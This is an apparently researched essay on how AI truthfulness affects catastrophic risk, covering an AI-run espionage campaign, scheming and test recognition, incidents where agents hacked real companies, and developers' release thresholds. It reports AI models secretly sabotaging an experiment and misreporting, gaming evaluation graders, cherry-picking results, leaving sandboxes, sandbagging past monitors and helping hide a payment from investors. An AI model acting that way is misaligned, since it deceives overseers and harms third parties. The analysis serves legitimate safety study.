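In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

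Claude's false statements hindered the attackers, who had to check its results carefully. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery.

This is direct evidence that falsehoods can limit a dangerous use of AI, but Anthropic didn't publish how often they occurred. It is also unclear whether Claude believed what it reported. The attackers would probably have kept some of their checks even with a perfectly truthful model, because they also had to decide when to move from exploring a network to attacking it and which stolen data to keep.

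Other experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as it sounded. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part. He still thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that the report gave defenders nothing they could act on.

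Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that outsiders didn't know where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to step in. Without those details, nobody can estimate how much human work a more truthful model would have saved.

By spring 2026, an AI model could sometimes complete a long simulated attack with nobody checking its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a practice network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

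A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second practice network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If every step were equally likely to end the attempt, a model that finishes all 32 steps 30% of the time would have a 3.7% chance of failing at each step, and one that finishes 60% of the time would have a 1.6% chance. The steps are unlikely to be equally hard, and with only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could easily be luck. But even at the lower success rate, a model can sometimes complete a long attack without a person to catch its errors.

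AISI didn't measure hallucination, so these results don't show that the models held fewer false beliefs than the one GTG-1002 used. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since GPT-5.5 could finish the simulated attack despite a very high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. An agent that wrongly believes it has a working password finds out when it tries the password, but a person reading the agent's report doesn't. The obstacle may therefore have shrunk because models got better at hacking or at recovering from mistakes. AISI's later *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a stalled attack doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

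The practice networks also had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, one wrong guess might end the attack, so a model would have to be surer before acting, much as the agent on the server did when the penalty for a wrong deletion was heavier. False beliefs may still limit attacks on well-defended networks, so truer beliefs could add most to the risk there.

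### Biological misuse

An agent can attack a computer network by itself, but most people who wanted to misuse biology would have to do the laboratory work themselves. The risk then depends on whether the model's advice is true and whether the person can follow it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such advice helps. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the web. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

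The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

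Other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even made success less likely, but they probably didn't triple the chance of it.

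Wrong advice may have been part of the problem. In the transcripts, models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

They did not test this explanation, though. The trial compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so it can't show how people would have done with a more accurate model. Other explanations are plausible too. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that some of them may not have known how to get useful answers.

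If wrong advice did hold people back, more accurate models would raise the risk, most of all from novices, who can't correct the errors themselves. Better calibration would help them less. A model that admitted it didn't know which material to use would save a novice from a wasted attempt, but the novice still wouldn't know which one to request. With either change, novices would still need to learn how to handle cells. The models in the trial are also old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

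### Loss of control

A model might also cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own. Researchers call it "scheming" when a model pretends to share its developers' aims while waiting for a chance to pursue different ones. To scheme well, a model would need situational awareness, meaning true beliefs about itself and its setting. It would have to know that it is an AI model, that its developers would retrain it if they discovered its aims, and whether they are currently testing it.

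Suppose a scheming model gains 10 points if it misbehaves in real use but loses 90 if it misbehaves in a test, because its developers then retrain it. If p is the probability that the situation is real, misbehaving earns the model 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90 points on average. The model therefore gains on average only if it is more than 90% sure that the situation is real. If half of the situations it meets are tests and it can't tell which, it behaves well in all of them. If it learns to tell them apart 95% of the time, whether they are tests or real, it passes 95% of its tests and misbehaves in 95% of the real situations.

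The change in this example comes only from the model's beliefs about its own situation. A model could know a lot about history and medicine and still be unable to recognise a test. But an agent needs some situational awareness to do its work properly, because it has to know which systems it can reach, what its tools do and whether a change will affect real users. Training a model for long tasks may therefore give it much of what it would need for scheming, whether or not its score on factual questions improves.

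*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which true beliefs made an agent's misconduct more effective. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing a research agent in a fictional AI project, objected to an experiment. It read its colleagues' messages and reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, they would notice and restart it. So it secretly altered the experiment to have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

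Gemini's prediction about its colleagues was reasonable. An agent that wrongly expected them to give up might have cancelled the experiment openly, and they would at least have known about the disagreement. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs, and the eleven other models did so in one of their 220 runs combined. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini, so these figures don't show how often such interference would happen in ordinary use.

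Gemini voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected how often it interfered.

Situational awareness doesn't give a model harmful aims. If current models have none, the lack of a motive limits scheming, and truer beliefs would change little. If a future model did have such aims, truer beliefs would make it better at hiding them, while honesty would make it more likely to reveal them when asked. Truthfulness research that improves both accuracy and honesty could therefore raise or lower the risk of scheming.

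### Delegation and over-trust

A more reliable agent can also raise the risk because people may give it more autonomy. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. Anthropic also found that people were using the model "more autonomously and agentically" than any earlier one, and that the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. Greater skill probably explains much of the extra autonomy, but reliability matters too, since people have little reason to review every step if they never find mistakes.

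OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) had warned of a similar problem, in which hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful. People learn to trust a model when it is right about subjects they know, and then believe it about subjects they don't. Errors also become harder to spot as models improve, so people are less likely to check.

Whether people's trust in a more accurate agent cancels the benefit of fewer errors depends on how much work they hand over. Suppose a company's old agent gets 10% of its actions wrong, and a person reviews half of its actions. The new agent gets 1% wrong, so the person trusts it more and reviews only 2%.

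| | Actions | Wrong actions | Share reviewed | Wrong actions that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| New agent, same work | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | about 10 |
| New agent, ten times the work | 10,000 | 100 | 2% | 98 |

With the same amount of work, the company is still safer with the new agent. It would have missed only 5 wrong actions, though, if the person had kept reviewing half of the agent's actions. Once the company gives the agent ten times as much work, it misses about twice as many wrong actions as before. If it also trusts the new agent with more important systems, each missed action could do more damage.

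### Accidents and false reports

For any given task, an agent with fewer false beliefs should have fewer accidents. Google's coding agent, for example, overwrote files because it was wrong about whether a directory existed. The same kind of mistake by an agent running a hospital's computers or a power grid could do far more harm, even if nobody intended it.

False reports, such as o3's claims to have run code, should become rarer too, which would make agents easier to supervise. But more accurate beliefs only prevent false reports made by mistake. Gemini correctly believed that the experiment in the simulation had been ineffective when it reported a routine success, so only greater honesty would have prevented that report.

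More accurate reports from an agent help whoever supervises it, including criminals. GTG-1002's operators supervised Claude much as an ordinary company would, and Claude's false reports slowed their work.

### When models took real companies for part of an exercise

Some agents have done real harm while apparently believing they were in a simulation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each case, the model was doing an exercise to find information hidden on a fictional network. The model had been told that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

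By this account, the models mistook real targets for simulated ones, but not always for the whole run. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but this never led it to stop, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026. It published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model also attacked a real company, but stopped once it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

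If a false belief had been the only cause, all three models should have stopped when they saw what they were doing, but only the research model did. The cases show that a true belief can prevent harm in one model but not in another. They don't show that newer models are more careful, because they differed in many other ways.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions.

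In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic now named two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish a task even though this could cause harm.

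The new explanation rests partly on a test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise responses from real systems. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic showed other copies of the model the tool responses from the incident. Outside the original session, these copies judged that the responses came from real systems in 79% of cases. During the incident, the model had recognised this in only 1% of its actions. It had attributed the responses to the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the rest.

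Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation depends on what counts as a belief. MASK treats the answers a model gives under no pressure as its beliefs, and by that standard Mythos 5 could mostly tell that the systems were real. It sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, so its behaviour doesn't show which it believed. Anthropic has conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from its writing alone.

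The gap between 79% and 1% may overstate the bias. Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, and it had some reason to believe this. If the copies didn't see those instructions, part of the gap could come from ordinary trust in what people had said. But when Anthropic reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

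Something similar happened at AISI in late July, although AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nearly all of these runs used Mythos 5. In some, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to exceed its limits to solve the exercise. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't determine when the agents thought they were in a test.

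Harm done under a mistaken belief should become rarer as models get better at recognising real systems, but by less if a model's goal of finishing its task affects what it believes. The same ability would also help a scheming model recognise tests. Developers can't easily teach a model to recognise a real company without also helping it recognise the fake ones used in tests.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

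When a model does something harmful, Lynch and colleagues ask whether it failed to see the harm or saw it and went ahead, because the two cases call for different safeguards. Truer beliefs help a model see harm, so they are most useful against accidents, provided that people don't hand over new work faster than the error rate falls. They don't help when a misaligned model understands what its developers want and decides against it. A more accurate picture of the world then makes the model more effective, so safety depends on its aims and honesty.

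The effect on misuse risk depends on what the false beliefs are about. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling it that it was helping to test defences. The attack was possible because Claude believed them, though its false beliefs about the networks it was attacking made it less useful to them. A model that was better at detecting such lies might refuse more often, but its technical knowledge might also make it more useful to anyone who still fooled it.

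Seeing the harm doesn't always stop a model from helping to cause it, though. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a company that was closing down. It found a record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, helped him write to an investor without mentioning the payment, and removed it from the company's accounts when he asked. In a similar run, the model recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. It had access to accurate information about the payment both times.

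Even a model that always recognised and refused misuse would protect people only while its refusals stayed in place. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Users can often train away such a model's refusals easily. The model would then help them even if it knew who they were, and they would keep the full benefit of its truer beliefs about the systems they want to attack.

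## How do developers assess the risk before release?

The largest AI developers decide which safeguards a model needs by testing it for dangerous skills and comparing the results with limits they set in advance. If truer beliefs make a model a better agent, these tests should detect the improvement, as long as they measure its performance on long tasks as well as its knowledge.

### From a threat to a decision

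A developer begins by describing how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two threats from autonomous models. In one, people rely heavily on a model and give it access to sensitive systems, where its actions make a later catastrophe much more likely. In the other, a model automates or greatly speeds up the work of large teams of top researchers in a field such as weapons or AI, and the fast progress threatens international security.

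The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biology and chemistry, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The next step is testing, which can easily underestimate a model's abilities. For its biology tests, Anthropic tries several versions from different stages of training, including one without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. It gives them tools, usually lets them reason at length, and reports the highest score.

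The software that runs the agent can matter as much as the model. In one test, an agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. With Anthropic's standard software, Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster, short of the 200-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 8 hours of human work. With an experimental version of the software, it made the kernel 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours.

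Developers still have to interpret the scores. OpenAI found it hard to say what score on three new biology tests would indicate a dangerous level of skill, so it used a survey of 14 outside experts to set provisional thresholds. Developers also ask specialists to work with a model and judge it, and they give early versions to outside testers.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement after staff comment on the evidence. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model that crosses a threshold may still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the more serious of the company's two levels. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skill,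 although the company's policy didn't require this.

Developers may have to start assessing a model's risk before release, because their own staff can give it access to important systems. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, the first time it had held such a review.

### How three companies define automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives their thresholds for AI research, using the April 2025 edition for OpenAI and the September 2025 edition for Google DeepMind.

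| Framework | Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress (for example, double it) by automating research |
| OpenAI | High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
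| OpenAI | Critical | Automate AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at about five times the 2024 speed |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

A model that tripled the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold, but that speedup alone would not reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level is easier to reach than either, because it concerns how much a model helps each researcher, and more productive researchers don't necessarily make progress proportionally faster. Anthropic, for example, expects doubling the pace of progress to take far more than doubling its staff or their output per hour.

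Anthropic also tries to count only the acceleration that AI itself causes, because it is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Hiring more people and buying more chips would speed up progress even if the company's models contributed nothing.

None of these definitions mentions truthfulness. Under them, a model's false beliefs matter only if they stop it from doing the work. This makes sense for a threshold, which describes a dangerous ability whatever its cause, but developers still have to work out whether a more truthful model is closer to having that ability.

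### Testing Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided that the first of its two autonomy threats applied to Mythos Preview. In a separate assessment, it rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It decided that the second threat, automated research, did not yet apply, and gives its reasons in the autonomy chapter of the system card.

The chapter starts with tests of research skills that have no maximum score.

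| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human work that Anthropic equates with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, standard software | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | over 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
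| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Anthropic had used these tests to rule out danger, since a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Passing them is much less informative, because a model can do 40 hours of well-defined work and still be unable to run a research project. Mythos Preview passed every mark in the table except the one for the compiler, so Anthropic reported the scores only for comparison and did not use them in its decision.

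Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. When it had to speed up the training of a language model, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, which then only had to look up the result. In the forecasting test, it found the data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic left these runs out of the scores and had people check every top-scoring run.

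Both tricks required an accurate understanding of how the test worked, as did GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. The tricks made the model's scores a less reliable measure of its research ability, at least until someone noticed them.

### Staff opinion and the pace of progress

Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's extensive experience using Mythos Preview. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

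Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not discuss the question with the respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered both numbers, as it had for the previous model. The main weaknesses staff reported included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, following instructions, checking work and "epistemics", which roughly means forming beliefs well.

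One measurement seemed to show that the model had crossed the threshold, which describes a doubling of the pace of improvement. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score, adapting a method from Epoch AI, and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen date. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date, so Anthropic had to explain why the model had not crossed the threshold.

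Anthropic offered four reasons. The people responsible for the gains said they had made them without much help from AI, although Anthropic could share the details only with outside reviewers. The measurement also covers past progress, so any help from AI would have come from models that preceded Mythos Preview. Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself and found them exaggerated. In some cases, the model had only carried out an approach that a person had specified.

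The remaining reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power, and that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect at the time. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power e. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the pace, then 40^e = 2, which makes e about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then multiply the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

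Truthfulness might affect these gains by reducing the time people spend checking a model's work. A job that takes someone eight hours without AI would take two hours of their time at a fourfold gain and 12 minutes at a 40-fold gain. Nobody can check much of a day's work in 12 minutes, so a gain that large probably requires people to accept most of the model's output unchecked. A model that needed less checking could therefore move a company closer to the threshold even if it couldn't solve harder problems.

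### Errors that counted against the model

To show what staff had seen, Anthropic published three examples of Mythos Preview falling short of its researchers.

In the first, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting techniques for one kind of AI chip to another. The model produced a long document with interactive figures, and during the session the user caught four independent factual errors, by Anthropic's count. The tutorial's main point was irrelevant because the model had not checked which method the company's production models used. The user requested a "triple-check", which found more faults, including a function the model had invented. The model later mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished.

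Most of these factual errors were also unverified claims. Anthropic notes that the model could reach the right answer once the user asked, but did not check its claims before writing them down. To know how far the training run had got, the model needed to reread the number, and having more facts in its memory would not have helped.

The second example is mostly a failure of calibration. A user asked whether Anthropic's software interface rejects two user messages in a row. The model correctly said it doesn't, but invented a reason why some code seemed to avoid sending them. It then claimed, just as confidently, that the interface does reject them, relying on outdated documentation it remembered. When the user asked it to test this, a single request showed that the interface accepts such messages. The model then said it had been wrong about everything, although its first answer had been right.

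A well-calibrated model would have noticed that it was unsure and run the test first. The test was free information in Good's sense, or very nearly, but the model checked only when the user told it to.

In the third example, unlike in the others, the model seems to have known the truth. After speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded one result of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

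That result was about two standard deviations faster than usual. If the measurements are normally distributed, a single run has roughly a 2% chance of being that fast, but the chance of at least one such run in 160 is about 97%. The recorded 1.4% improvement was therefore no evidence that the program had become faster. The model described the measurement as lucky in its own notes. More accurate beliefs would not have corrected the record, because the problem was which result the model reported.

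Outside testers found related weaknesses when they gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning task whose solution depended on five main insights. The model rediscovered four of them, which the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it had too little time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough, and drew overconfident conclusions.

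Anthropic has named unreliability as one reason a model stays below an autonomy threshold. This is some of the most direct support for the hypothesis from real work, because the people who reported these errors were trying to use the model for research. Anthropic also said that several employees had been working full-time on such problems for months and that better instructions would not generally solve them.

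But the examples don't show how much closer to the threshold the model would be without the errors. They came from several versions of the model, and Anthropic picked them from internal reports of problems because they were representative and easy to share. A model that never made a false claim might still lack research taste or misunderstand the organisation's priorities. Anthropic lists both as weaknesses, and neither is obviously a matter of truthfulness.

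Poor calibration also appears in the card's biology chapter. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached its higher biology and chemistry threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but bad at judging how complicated an experiment needed to be and which plans were feasible. In a trial where participants planned a catastrophe, every plan made with the model's help had a critical flaw.

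### Findings on newer models

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about automated research in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model's research skills at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, but far short of those of the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and it reports that outside testing supported this. By then, its overall rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had risen from very low in April to low.

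Opus 5.5 also had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher biology threshold. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human experts.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra relies more on new tests. To assess AI self-improvement, OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. This was clearly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score but below the score OpenAI associates with its High level.

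Debugging depends heavily on true beliefs about the task. The agent often has to search through a lot of code and experimental results, form a hypothesis about what went wrong, and drop it if the evidence is against it. But the overall score does not show how many of Astra's failures came from false beliefs.

In other tests in the same group, Astra writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware, competes in data science contests, or trains small language models. In one test, an agent has five hours and a single chip to improve an existing model on a target benchmark. It receives no reward if an AI judge decides it cheated, for example by training on the hidden test questions.

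Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the environment, so Mythos 5.2 must often have left them unfinished. On a test that counted only completed tasks, that restraint would look like a loss of skill, much as declining to answer when unsure does.

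### Where the cards put hallucination

Anthropic covers truthfulness in a different part of the Mythos Preview card, the alignment assessment. Its chapter on honesty and hallucinations includes tests on factual questions in English and other languages, questions with false premises, and the MASK benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also lists a marked improvement in hallucination among its alignment findings. Both cards treat hallucination as part of a model's behavior and research skill as one of its capabilities.

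OpenAI also separates them. Its chapter on hallucination uses ChatGPT conversations users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the errors users had reported, especially when it had little time to reason.

Two further tests, in the chapter on alignment, are closer to the work of an agent. One measures how often a model misleads the user about a coding task, for instance by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. The other test gives the model a question that would normally require a search and disables the search tool. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that it couldn't search.

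The broken search tool resembles the missing-tool test by Yin and colleagues. Astra is a better agent than Sol and more often admits that the tool is missing, so the trade-off Yin and colleagues found in a small model is not inevitable. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the comparison can't show whether honesty helped, harmed or did not affect Astra's research skills.

The autonomy chapter of the Mythos Preview card doesn't use any of the hallucination results, and neither does the self-improvement chapter of the Astra card or the summary of the autonomy finding for Opus 5.5. None of the three treats a fall in hallucination as a reason to test a model's autonomy again. The nearest thing to a link is a remark elsewhere in the Mythos Preview card that staff had given the model more access and less supervision because it was reliable.

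Anthropic's rules are unlikely to create such a link on their own. Under version 3 of its policy, the company must publish a new analysis of a model's capabilities and propensities if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last full risk report. Hallucination would count as a propensity, but the trigger for the analysis is capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both compare the new model with a stronger existing one and conclude that the new model is no more capable overall. A model that was equally capable but made far fewer false claims could likewise fail to trigger a new analysis.

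Whether Anthropic should reassess the model's autonomy depends on why its false claims became rarer. If Anthropic mostly made the model guess less, as Google did with Gemini, the model would probably be no better at writing the tutorial, because its errors there concerned facts it could have looked up. A fall in false reports about its own work would be a stronger reason to reassess, because Anthropic based its case that Mythos Preview could not replace researchers partly on such errors.

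### Criticisms of the process

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2025 that OpenAI did not measure autonomy. The Astra card partly addresses this. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without human intervention", and its experts tested Astra for this. They gave it a goal and a browser's source code, and supervised it for safety without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had adapted the attack to the official release.

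That is a demanding test of autonomy, but it covers only one field. A company would learn little from it about how long Astra could run its accounts department without supervision. The AI research tests are also limited to one field. Most of them have a clear measure of success, so they leave out the vague, week-long tasks that Anthropic's staff thought Mythos Preview was weak at.

A second complaint is that developers keep running out of hard tests. Anthropic concedes this about its research tasks, and OpenAI has retired several tests because models had nearly reached the top score. Replacing them takes time, and a new test can be faulty. OpenAI dropped one biology test partly because early versions of Astra inferred from a setting's name that only one of the five candidates in each question was correct.

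Harder tests would help where existing scores no longer distinguish between models. They would do less to show how well a model would perform in a real job, because a test needs a clear way to mark the answer. Anthropic based its judgement that Mythos Preview was no substitute for its researchers on the kind of work that is hardest to turn into a test.

The most serious objection is that the decision now rests on staff opinion. Anthropic's employees know the model well, but they work for a company that wants to sell it, and 18 is a small sample. Outsiders can't check their judgement. One criticism of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 was that its conclusions were probably right but the published evidence supported them only weakly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards as thezvi, warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down, although he agreed with releasing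 that model.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It says that its judgements increasingly depend on opinion instead of easily interpreted results, and that it found problems late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. It was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than in its conclusion about any earlier model. But it argues that its researchers are well placed to judge whether a model meets the threshold, because the threshold is whether the model can do their jobs.

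In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz says he thinks this approach went wrong in November, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cites a METR report from a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He argues that with an estimate so close to 2, Anthropic could not be confident that the true figure was lower.

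The reply to Mowshowitz draws partly on details he gives himself. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, similar in capability to Mythos 5.2 but not the same. The early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The central estimate is also below 2. But Anthropic wants its threshold to give warning early in a feedback loop, and a plausible range that reaches 3 is hard to reconcile with that aim unless the company acts before it is sure.

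The estimates in this dispute have also risen quickly, if they are comparable at all. The figures for Mythos Preview in April implied an acceleration of about 1.3 under the simple power rule, and METR's estimate in November was 1.9. The two come from different methods, and neither shows how much of the change, if any, came from models making fewer errors. Calibration was apparently still a weakness. In the biology section of the Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimates how new a small variation on existing work is.

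A model could also hide its ability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, at least when researchers told it to. Both versions of Claude 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It tries to compensate with monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and studies of the models' internal workings. These findings show no sign that either model held back in its autonomy tests, but a low score is less reassuring when a model can recognise a test and deliberately fail it undetected.

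### Outside testers and the EU code

Outside testers deal with some of these problems because they don't sell the model. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and METR, AISI and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also gave outside reviewers research details about Mythos Preview that it would not publish.

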